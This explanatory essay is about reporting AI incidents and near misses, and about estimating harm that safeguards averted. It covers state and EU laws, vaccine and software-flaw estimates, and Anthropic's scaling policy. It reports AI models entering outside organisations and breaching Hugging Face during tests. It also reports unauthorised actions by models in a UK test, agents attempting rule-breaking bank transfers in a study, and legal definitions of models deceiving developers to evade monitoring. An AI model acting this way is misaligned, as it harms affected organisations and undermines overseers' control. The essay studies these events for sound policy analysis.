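The public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports in 2024. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), it and similar databases covered only tangible harms from AI systems already in use, and did not track near misses or vulnerabilities. These databases also depend on somebody outside the AI company finding out about an incident. Two of the three organisations that Claude models entered during Anthropic's tests had not noticed, so they could not have reported it.

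AI developers know much more about attempted misuse, and some of them publish reports on it. In November 2025, Anthropic described a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude to target about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

A report like this is much better evidence of a threat than a count of refused requests, such as the 250,000 requests for election images that ChatGPT declined, because investigators have looked at what the users were trying to do. But the company chooses which cases to describe, usually doesn't say how many others it found, and can't count the misuse it missed. It also rarely knows what people did after it banned them, and some will have moved to another model.

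### What developers have to report by law

California's SB 53 has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

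- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
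- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

When nobody has been harmed, this part of the law can require a report only for deception by the model. It does not require one if a thief copies a model's weights and has not yet hurt anyone, or if a user spends months trying to get help with a biological weapon and a classifier blocks every request. The wording does not make clear whether a failed attempt at deception counts.

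*The Courtesy Regime* concludes that California's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach, mainly because nobody was hurt and OpenAI had switched off the relevant safeguards itself. That is probably right, but the essay is wrong that the law has no explicit exemption for evaluations, because it has one for tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption would not have applied. The state would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI rather than merely finding a hole in its defences.

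New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same four kinds of incident as California.

The first version of the RAISE Act went further, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It covered events that had harmed nobody if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Examples included stolen weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could well have qualified. The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed them in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Even the first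 version would probably not have covered most blocked requests, since a control that stops an attacker has not failed.

Both state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that builds an equally capable model with fewer operations does not have to report incidents involving that model, although California encourages developers to do so.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. It excludes events that could have led to one of these outcomes but did not.

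The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. It requires them to track and document relevant information and to report incidents without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, so companies that follow it may have to report some events that California does not require them to report. The EU's power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

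| Rule | Deadline | Must a developer report a near miss? | Must it report a user's blocked attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Only some deception by a model | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Only some deception by a model | No |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay, under the code | No, though the code covers some security breaches | No |

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If nobody has died and no model has been caught deceiving its developer, the summary could contain no incidents, even if developers stopped several serious attacks that year. Readers who don't know the definition of an incident could easily take an empty summary as official confirmation that there was nothing to stop.

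### Why attempts need their own count

Suppose two companies each ask an AI agent to make 1,000 payments, and no improper payment goes through at either. The first company's agent never tried to break the rules, while the second's tried 800 times and a filter stopped it every time. A record of outcomes would be the same for both. But if the filter begins to miss 1% of violations, the first company will still have no improper payments and the second will have about eight.

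In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to measure attempts and outcomes separately. They put two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in charge of transfers at a simulated bank. The rules banned transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. Each model faced the same requests under three conditions. In the first, it could only talk. In the second, it could make transfers, and the bank would let them through even if they broke the rules. In the third, it could try to make transfers, but the bank would block any that broke the rules.

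Llama never recommended breaking the rules when it could only talk, but it often broke them when it could act, although nobody had asked it to evade anything. For requests that required some arithmetic first, Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. They conclude that judging an AI agent only by the harm it causes will underestimate the danger, because barriers can hide how often it attempts violations.

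The conclusion is sound, but the two percentages don't show that barriers stopped half of the violations. The attempt rate comes from the condition in which the bank blocked violations. The completion rate comes from the condition in which the bank let them through, so a barrier can't explain why that rate is low.

The gap may come from how the researchers counted. Their 1,500 tests work out at 50 for each combination of model, request type and condition, but they report 100 cases for this comparison. If Llama broke the rules in 41 of the 50 cases where the bank allowed it, that is 82% of those cases but 41% of the 100 cases across both conditions. Llama may therefore have been equally likely to try to break the rules in both conditions. The study still demonstrates well that a model can talk safely and act unsafely, but it doesn't measure how well safeguards work, and it covers only two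 fairly old models and one kind of task.

AI developers could measure how often incidents happen better than aviation does, because their computers record what models do. Anthropic searched its test runs and found about one incident for every 47,000 runs. NASA can't calculate a similar rate because it only learns about the flights that people choose to report. Anthropic's figure would be too low if the search missed any incidents, and it covers tests rather than ordinary use.

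### Proposals for reporting near misses

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that developers tell governments, other developers and independent experts about near misses as well as actual harm. Developers would also report evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as deception, cyberattacks or work with biological weapons, and explain which safeguards they use. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of how a company trains its models. Developers would have to share their own information to receive anyone else's, which gives them a reason to join.

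California already requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from using models internally, normally every three months. A government can thus learn that a model has a dangerous capability before anyone misuses it. But these documents describe what a model could do in tests, and a developer can comply without disclosing how many people tried to misuse the model or how close they came.

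*The Courtesy Regime* recommends copying aviation more closely. It notes that ASRS is voluntary but supplements a legal duty to report accidents and an independent board that investigates them. It also recommends separating the body that receives reports from the one that punishes companies. The American state laws separate the two only partly. In New York, the office that receives incident reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. NASA, by contrast, may not give the FAA anything that would identify the person who made a report, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

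Individual pilots and mechanics report to ASRS, whereas the duty to report an AI incident falls on a company, which has to consider its legal liability and share price. A confidential channel for engineers might therefore collect more reports of near misses than a stricter duty on their employers would.

### Objections to publishing more

A developer that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and the public may conclude that the careful developer is less safe. Publishing the number of runs or conversations searched would help, because three incidents in 141,006 runs is a much lower rate than three in a hundred. Even so, a developer that searches harder will report a higher rate until its competitors search equally hard.

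Companies also choose what to publish, and *The Courtesy Regime* explains why customer pressure is unlikely to make AI companies disclose more. Some economists argue that the safest company will publish its record to stand out, which will make customers suspicious of the others, so the next safest will publish too, until only the worst company is silent. The paper's objection is that customers can be suspicious of silence only if they know that a company has something to disclose, and Anthropic itself didn't know about its three incidents until it looked for them.

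A developer can also benefit from staying silent, at least for a while. During a British government test that began in late July 2026, testers identified nineteen unauthorised actions by AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible for two, while the developer behind the rest went unnamed and avoided bad publicity. In October, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute published accounts of what Claude Mythos 5 had done in what appears to be the same test.

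Detailed reports can help attackers by showing which tricks nearly worked. This is a good reason to keep some reports confidential, as California and New York do, but not to keep the totals secret. A developer could publish the number of serious attempts it stopped and their general categories without explaining the methods. But there are so few large developers that even an anonymous summary may reveal which company it is about.

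A near miss can reassure people as easily as it alarms them, depending on how they interpret it. Dillon concludes that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act, and that the story told with them also matters. Companies will be tempted to tell the reassuring story that their safeguards worked. Sometimes that will be accurate, as when the first of several safeguards stops a clumsy request. But if the first two failed and the last one caught the attacker, the company should say that too.

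## Estimating harm that did not happen

Even a complete log of near misses and blocked attempts wouldn't show how many injuries a safeguard prevented. Researchers in other fields estimate that kind of number by subtraction:

averted harm = expected harm without the measure − observed harm

They can count the observed harm, at least roughly, but they have to estimate the harm expected without the measure.

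The subtraction can also give a measure credit for luck. Suppose a town averages $10 million in flood damage a year until it builds a wall. The next year the river stays low and never reaches the wall, but the subtraction still gives $10 million of averted harm. Over several decades the lucky and unlucky years would roughly cancel out. For a single year, it is better to estimate the damage that year's weather would have caused without the wall, which in this case is zero.

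### Four ways to estimate the missing number

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to estimate harm that did not happen. In the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, researchers randomly gave about 43,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo. Starting a week after the second dose, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19. The groups were almost the same size and were assigned at random, so the vaccine prevented about 154 cases.

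The main weakness of trials is that they are too small to measure rare harms. This trial recorded too few COVID-19 deaths to show how many the vaccine prevented. Researchers can also make mistakes when they apply trial results to a whole population. A common method takes the difference in infection rates between unvaccinated and vaccinated people each week, multiplies it by the number of vaccinated people, and adds up the weeks. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* shows that this method is biased even with data from a randomised trial. In an invented example, a vaccine is perfect, people can catch the disease only once, and each week the disease infects half of the unvaccinated people who have not yet had it. For 100 vaccinated people, the method gives 50 averted infections a week, or 150 after three weeks, although at most 100 could have been infected.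 The right answer is about 88. The error is small for deaths if the disease kills few of the people it infects.

When nobody has run a trial, researchers can compare places that adopted a measure at different times. *The Impact of the Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign on All-Cause Mortality* (Agrawal, Sood and Whaley, 2023) compared countries that received vaccines earlier or later and estimated that vaccination averted 2.4 million deaths. According to CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*, the main analysis covered only 43 countries, where the estimate was 1.14 million. The researchers then extrapolated to 141 countries, so more than half of the total comes from places outside the main analysis. The method's main weakness is that early adopters differ from late ones. Rich countries generally got vaccines first, and if one of them vaccinated people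 just as a wave of infections was ending anyway, researchers could mistakenly attribute the decline to the vaccine.

A simulation can remove the measure and leave everything else in place. *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines in the first months* modelled four epidemics with and without vaccines. Vaccines changed the number of deaths by about 1% in London, 10% in British Columbia, 16% in Lombardy and 51% in São Paulo. An estimate for one place can therefore be a very poor guide to another, even when the measure is similar. The weakness of simulation is that modellers have to decide what people would have done without the measure. In the "world avoided" simulations of the ozone layer, for example, they assumed that governments never responded.

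Engineers can calculate how much damage a flood or earthquake of a given strength would do to a building with and without protection. Using such methods, the National Institute of Building Sciences, an American non-profit, estimated in 2019 that federal grants for disaster protection save about $6 for every $1 spent. Healy and Malhotra's statistical comparison of counties put the savings from similar spending at $15 per $1. Engineering estimates depend on assumptions about how often disasters happen, which is usually harder to know than how a wall or roof will fail.

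### Deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines

Estimates of the lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines vary widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) fitted a model of the virus's spread to official COVID-19 deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. When run again without vaccines, the model produced 14.4 million more deaths in the year from 8 December 2020. Because official records miss many deaths, the paper also fitted the model to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million.

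Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, estimated that vaccination saved only 2.5 million lives worldwide up to October 2024. They attributed 57% of these to the period after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. That leaves about 1.1 million for roughly the year that Watson and colleagues studied. The lower of Watson's two estimates is about 13 times as high.

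Ioannidis and colleagues did not simulate the spread of the virus. For each age group, they multiplied four numbers:

lives saved = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × share of those who would have died × share of deaths the vaccine prevents

Before Omicron, the figures for vaccinated people aged 70 or over who lived at home and had not already had the virus were 20%, 1.8% and 75%. Multiplying them gives 2,700 lives saved per million of these people.

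| Assumption about the period before Omicron | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Infections without vaccines | The model calculates them, with people mixing as much as they really did | 20% of vaccinated people would have caught the virus |
| Who got the vaccine | People at high risk first, then the oldest | The same share of every age group from 30 upwards |
| Protection of unvaccinated people | Included | Not included |
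| Deaths from overcrowded hospitals | Included | Not included |

The estimate depends most on how many infections would have occurred without vaccines. Many countries lifted their restrictions in 2021 because people had been vaccinated. Watson and colleagues removed the vaccines from their model but kept the extra mixing that followed, and in the version based on excess deaths, 31.4 million people die in a year. Governments would probably have brought back restrictions long before deaths reached that level, but the researchers made no adjustment because they could not predict how governments and the public would have reacted. Their figure is best understood as the number of deaths if vaccines had been missing and nobody had become more careful. Vaccines also let people stop avoiding one another, a benefit that a count of lives leaves out.

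The 20% figure is also uncertain, and Ioannidis and colleagues tried values from 10% to 40%. But infections can't explain the whole gap. Even if every vaccinated person would otherwise have caught the virus by November 2021, the estimate of 1.1 million would rise only fivefold, to about 5.4 million. Ioannidis and colleagues suspect that the earlier model also used death rates and vaccine effectiveness that were too high. Their own assumption that 75-year-olds were no more likely than 35-year-olds to have been vaccinated probably makes their figure too low, since many countries vaccinated old people first. Protection of unvaccinated people matters less, because it accounts for only 21% of the 19.8 million.

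The published margins of error give little idea of how far apart the estimates are. Watson and colleagues gave a 95% range of 13.7 to 15.9 million for their first figure and 19.1 to 20.4 million for their second. These ranges don't overlap, although they come from the same model and cover the same year. Each range covers only the uncertainty that remains if its assumptions are right. Ioannidis and colleagues got 1.4 to 4.0 million by changing one assumption at a time and 1.0 to 6.0 million by changing two together.

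Agrawal and colleagues' estimate of 2.4 million lives saved, which covers only January to August 2021, falls between the other two estimates for that year. All three support the conclusion that vaccines saved more than a million lives, but they differ by a factor of ten or more, even though the disease had killed millions of people and researchers had tested the vaccines in large trials.

### What an AI developer can compare

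AI developers can give the same requests to copies of a model with and without safeguards, but a town can't go through the same storm with and without its flood wall. If the model gives 1,000 dangerous answers without safeguards and 10 with them, the safeguards stopped 990.

This comparison is limited even as a measure of answers, because replaying old requests leaves out what users would do next. A user who got a useful answer would ask further questions, and a user who was refused might rephrase the request or switch to another company's model.

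Getting from blocked answers to prevented injuries takes several more steps, and the developer can't observe most of them. In an invented example, safeguards block 10,000 dangerous answers in a year:

1. One in 1,000 would have gone to somebody who really meant to carry out an attack, which leaves 10.
2. One in 10 of those people could not have found the information elsewhere, which leaves 1.
3. One in 100 such people would have succeeded, which gives 0.01 attacks.
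4. A successful attack would have killed 1,000 people, so the safeguards prevented 10 expected deaths.

If each of the first three fractions could be ten times higher or lower, the estimate could range from 0.01 to 10,000 deaths. Counting the blocked answers more accurately would hardly narrow that range.

Some cases have fewer unknown steps. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The attempted theft was real and the sum was known, but the averted loss could still be less than $1.5 million, because the bank might have noticed the fraud without the model or recovered the money later. For common crimes like this, a company could also introduce a protection in different places at different times and compare the losses.

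### An estimate from repaired software flaws

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports another VulnCheck figure, that attackers exploit about 1.4% of all recorded flaws. At that rate, the simplest estimate is that the repairs prevented attackers from exploiting about three flaws (217 × 0.014).

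Both numbers are open to question. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws as patched. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck's count is lower because it includes only entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which the software's maintainers have released a patch. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Anthropic's partners found and repaired in their own products. Techzine reported in May that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than VulnCheck's whole count.

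The share of flaws that attackers exploit also varies. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 recorded flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%, and took this as a sign that the danger had been overstated. At the usual rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about six, and the chance of two or fewer would be only about 5%, so the difference is probably not just luck. The flaws may have been less useful to attackers than most, or too recent for many attackers to have used them yet. But the rate would also be low if maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers learned about them, so it doesn't show that the flaws were harmless.

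| Flaws repaired | Share that attackers would have exploited | Exploited flaws averted |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | 0.45% | 1 |
| 217 | 1.4% | 3 |
| 629 | 1.4% | 9 |
| 900 (629 plus Firefox, if none overlap) | 1.4% | 13 |
| 900 | 14%, if AI made exploitation ten times as common | 126 |

Even the largest of these numbers could understate the benefit, because they are counts of flaws and not measures of damage. One flaw in the ledger, in the encryption library wolfSSL, let attackers forge the digital certificates that computers use to check each other's identity. Exploiting a flaw like that could do more harm than exploiting hundreds of minor ones.

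The 1.4% also reflects what attackers have been able to do so far. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is already changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. The tenfold increase in the table is only a scenario, though. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports that the number of recorded flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%.

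Three may also be too many, because somebody else might have found and fixed the same flaws before any attacker used them. VulnCheck noted in June that another team, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. If others would have fixed half of the 217 flaws in time, the estimate falls to about one and a half.

VulnCheck also cites the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as evidence of this, but it seems to misread them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates show that its models found the same flaws repeatedly, not that other people found them first.

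A repair also protects nobody until people install it, and Anthropic acknowledges that many may not have. Publishing a repair can even help attackers for a while, because they can study it to find the flaw and then attack computers that still run the old version.

### Catastrophes without a precedent

All of these methods need some record of similar events. Researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people because many people in both groups caught COVID-19, and engineers have measured what earlier floods did to houses. Nobody has such a record for a mass-casualty attack planned with AI.

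A trial would need a huge number of unprotected groups before one of them suffered such an attack, and no government could allow it. Comparing countries doesn't work well either, because an engineered disease could spread from a country with weak rules to one with strict rules and harm both. A simulation or an engineering estimate is possible, but somebody has to supply the probability of an attack.

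Suppose an attack would kill 10 million people, and safeguards cut the chance of it happening by 90%. Someone who thinks the chance without safeguards is 1% a year will calculate that they prevent 90,000 expected deaths a year. Someone who thinks it is one in a million will calculate nine. Neither estimate should persuade the other person, because each depends on the probability they disagree about. If the safeguards work as well as both assume, a year without an attack should barely change either opinion, since both would have thought an attack that year unlikely.

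### What can still be reported

Estimates can still be useful if they show which assumptions they depend on. A company could vary several assumptions at once, publish the resulting range, and state what it assumes attackers would have done without the safeguard. The low end should be zero if it is plausible that nobody would have attacked.

Analysts could also calculate how high the disputed probability of disaster would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. It pays for itself if the yearly chance without it is above 0.1%. People who disagree about the danger can accept that calculation and then argue about whether the chance is above 0.1%.

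Companies can more directly measure changes in the steps that lead to harm. Anthropic, for example, has tracked software flaws from 37,966 possible flaws to 5,087 reported to maintainers and 629 patched. These figures show that most of the delay comes from checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. The next useful figure would be the number of computers that have installed the repairs.

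For biological weapons, researchers could repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues, whose AI group used models without safety classifiers, and add a group that uses fully protected models. Comparing how many people in each group managed to grow cells, for instance, would show how much of any benefit from AI the safeguards remove. But making one step harder reduces harm only if attackers need that step and can't easily get round it.

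## What safety frameworks and advocates can say before and after a quiet period

A developer can make its account of a quiet year more credible by publishing its expectations beforehand, including a result that would prove it wrong.

### Forecasts and conditions to publish in advance

To make a useful forecast, advocates should state what they expect to happen with and without a safeguard, and by what date. Disasters are rare, so advocates should predict something more common, such as how many users will seriously seek a weapon or how often testers will get past the safeguard.

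In February 2026 Anthropic published a goal with some of these features. It wanted to have an internal method of finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it offered rewards for the same work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the deadline, the test and the company's "moderate confidence" of success, and reports that it met the goal in October. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal concerned the quality of its testing, so meeting it is little evidence of how many people want such weapons.

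Advocates can commit themselves in the same way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted in April 2026 that Anthropic would ever make an "extended" and "importantly costly" pause, and promised to admit his error publicly if it did. In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. People can argue about whether that counts because Mowshowitz didn't define either term or set a minimum number of weeks.

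A framework should also state what evidence would justify relaxing a safeguard, such as a test showing that the model is harmless without it or that a narrower version works nearly as well. A quiet period isn't enough, because the safeguard may be the reason for it.

Strict conditions can distort the measurements they depend on. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, relay Anthropic's complaint that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause. The case for letting somebody else judge whether a model meets a condition is therefore stronger when the condition would cost the company more.

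### Declaring what a test assumes

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They list ten assumptions. Three concern existing models:

- The testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task could not do the dangerous task either.
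- The testers have drawn out enough of the model's abilities.

The other seven concern forecasts about future models. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop before a model gains a dangerous ability.

If each of the three assumptions about existing models had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be about a 73% chance that all three were true. If any were false, the null result would no longer be good evidence that the model was safe, though that wouldn't make the model dangerous.

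Barnett and Thiergart would also halt development if a developer could not justify its assumptions. This is much more demanding than asking for a list of assumptions, because they believe nobody can currently justify several of those about future models. Their rule, if applied strictly, could stop development no matter how reassuring the test results were. A government could require the list without adopting the halting rule.

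Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly follows the proposal. It divides its argument into numbered claims, including one that "threat modeling is sufficient", and lists ways the argument could be wrong. Another claim is that experience with earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. That comes close to arguing from a quiet record, but the company also lists the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, so readers can see which assumption to challenge.

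### Two statements about the same quiet year

Suppose an invented company uses a filter to stop its AI model from helping people make biological weapons. At the end of the year it could publish this:

> No biological attack involving our model occurred this year.

Or it could publish this:

> We know of no biological attack involving our model this year, but we don't know whether our filter prevented one. The filter reads each question and answer and blocks instructions for making dangerous viruses. Outside testers got dangerous answers to 300 of 500 questions without the filter and to 15 with it. The filter blocked 48,000 requests, most of them probably harmless. In January we forecast that about 20 users would seriously seek a weapon, and said that fewer than ten would mean we had overstated the threat. Our investigators concluded that nine did, so we overstated it. We also promised to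 narrow the filter if testers using the narrower version got no more than 25 dangerous answers. They got 20, so we will stop blocking general questions about laboratory equipment. An independent laboratory ran these tests and is publishing its own report. It also planted 20 fake attackers among our users, and we missed four. These results apply only to our current model.

The short statement is true whichever explanation of the quiet year is right. The longer one shows that the model could give dangerous answers and that the filter stopped most of them. It includes no claim that the filter saved lives, because there are many uncertain steps between a blocked answer and a prevented death.

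Investigators found nine real attackers. They caught 16 of the 20 planted fakes, so if the forecast average of 20 real attackers had been right, they should have found about 16. If attempts occur independently, the chance of finding nine or fewer would be only about 4%. The forecast was probably too high, unless real attackers hide better than fake ones. But the filter may have sent some attackers to other companies' models, so the low count alone would be a poor reason to remove it. The company narrows the filter only because a test showed that the narrower version still worked.

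Explaining how the filter works should also make the statement more persuasive, since Kominsky and colleagues found that people gave successful prevention more credit when they could see how it had worked. They didn't test whether admitting a wrong forecast helps. Admitting one could make a company more believable, or give its critics something to quote against it. The reason to admit the error is that readers need to know about it to judge the next forecast.

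### What current frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, requires some of these practices. The table describes version 3.0, which took effect in February.

| Practice | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Forecast results with and without a safeguard | Nothing specific |
| State when to tighten protections | Capability thresholds, each with planned protections |
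| State when to relax them | No specific test, but the company must report noteworthy changes and try not to raise the risk significantly |
| Declare assumptions | Publish the threats considered, the evidence and the reasoning |
| Publish what safeguards blocked | Discuss how effective they are, without having to give counts |
| Let outsiders check | A review of procedures about once a year, and of the risk analysis only in narrow cases |
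| Admit errors | Report missed safety goals, but not warnings that proved wrong |

The policy is stricter for models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic may change the details of its protections but promises to keep them at least as robust.

An earlier change shows how a company can relax a requirement based on reasoning about the threat. In May 2025, the month it introduced the stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to cover sophisticated insiders. It explained that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen if people bypassed the safeguards than if someone stole the model. Outsiders can dispute that argument, but it doesn't depend on the absence of thefts so far.

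OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both provisions concern competitors' behaviour, so they don't cover what to do with a safeguard after a quiet year.

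### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training or delay a release if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Version 3.0 removed that general commitment and separated the protections Anthropic would maintain whatever its competitors did from stronger ones it recommended for the whole industry. The company still promised to delay in a few situations, for example if it was clearly ahead with a highly capable model and could not make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. In April, it clarified that it also remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

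In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Its tests could no longer show that biological risk was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either. This left a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.
- Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth, and less interested in regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

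The policy also says that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's reasons did not include a claim that years without a biological attack showed the danger was small. But it had hoped that others would act once models reached its thresholds, and ambiguous test results did not persuade them. A clear result or a disaster might have. So unclear evidence can weaken support for a commitment even when the company that made it still believes the danger is real.

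The published reasons may not be the only ones. Anthropic had a commercial interest in being free to continue, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connects the change with pressure from the Pentagon. The timing alone doesn't show that this pressure caused the change.

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, since employees had described the policy as a real commitment to pause. He still thinks announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later. Chris Painter, the director of METR, liked the new public reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a series of small justifications leads the company to do something it would once have refused to do.

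Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and that the old policy already allowed weaker safeguards if competitors did not match them. They would have liked more promises that did not depend on what competitors did, such as minimum staffing for safety work.

The escape clause weakens the charge that Anthropic broke an absolute promise, but it doesn't address the complaint that employees encouraged people to believe the promise was absolute. The clause was in a footnote, where many readers could easily have missed it. Anthropic would probably have lost less trust if it had stated the conditions for relaxing its protections as prominently as the promise to pause.

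### Objections to claiming credit

A company's account of its own caution can look like advertising. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model until January to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company cited no specific incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a significant concession, but the same article reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The delay may not explain the whole rise, because Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

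In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) openly treats a reputation for responsibility as an advantage. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, so that those companies will copy those practices. Readers of a company's account should give more weight to details an advertiser would leave out, such as the four fake attackers that the invented company missed, and to checks by people whose income doesn't depend on the company.

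Advocates have an incentive not to concede a false alarm, because they can lose influence or funding by doing so. They should publish forecasts anyway, and people who dismiss the danger should also say in advance what would change their minds.

Critics can also discourage companies from admitting failures. In 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy, including finishing one round of evaluations three days late and omitting some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. A critic might reasonably suspect a convenient excuse, but if every admission brings only criticism, companies will stop making them.

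Some proof has to remain secret because details of blocked attacks could help the next attacker. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by providing for outside reviewers, who would see an almost complete version of its risk report and could state publicly whether the missing material affected their conclusions. But this review is mandatory only if the company both removes important information from the public version and has a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, although since April the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to approve its choices and request a review.

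Visible success can reassure people too much, as it did when Americans became less worried about future terrorism after one quiet New Year. The longer sample statement therefore ends by limiting the results to the current model.

### Relying less on averted disasters

Safety advocates could base more of their case on harms that already have victims, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They could show that these harms exist without having to prove what would have happened otherwise, and some measures against them, including incident reporting and better security, might also help against rarer dangers. But a fraud filter doesn't stop someone from making a pathogen, and advocates who mainly fear a catastrophe would look dishonest if they talked only about fraud.

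Visible incidents can also persuade developers themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Anthropic's November delay shows that a developer can slow down without a new incident, although critics had been pressuring the company for months.

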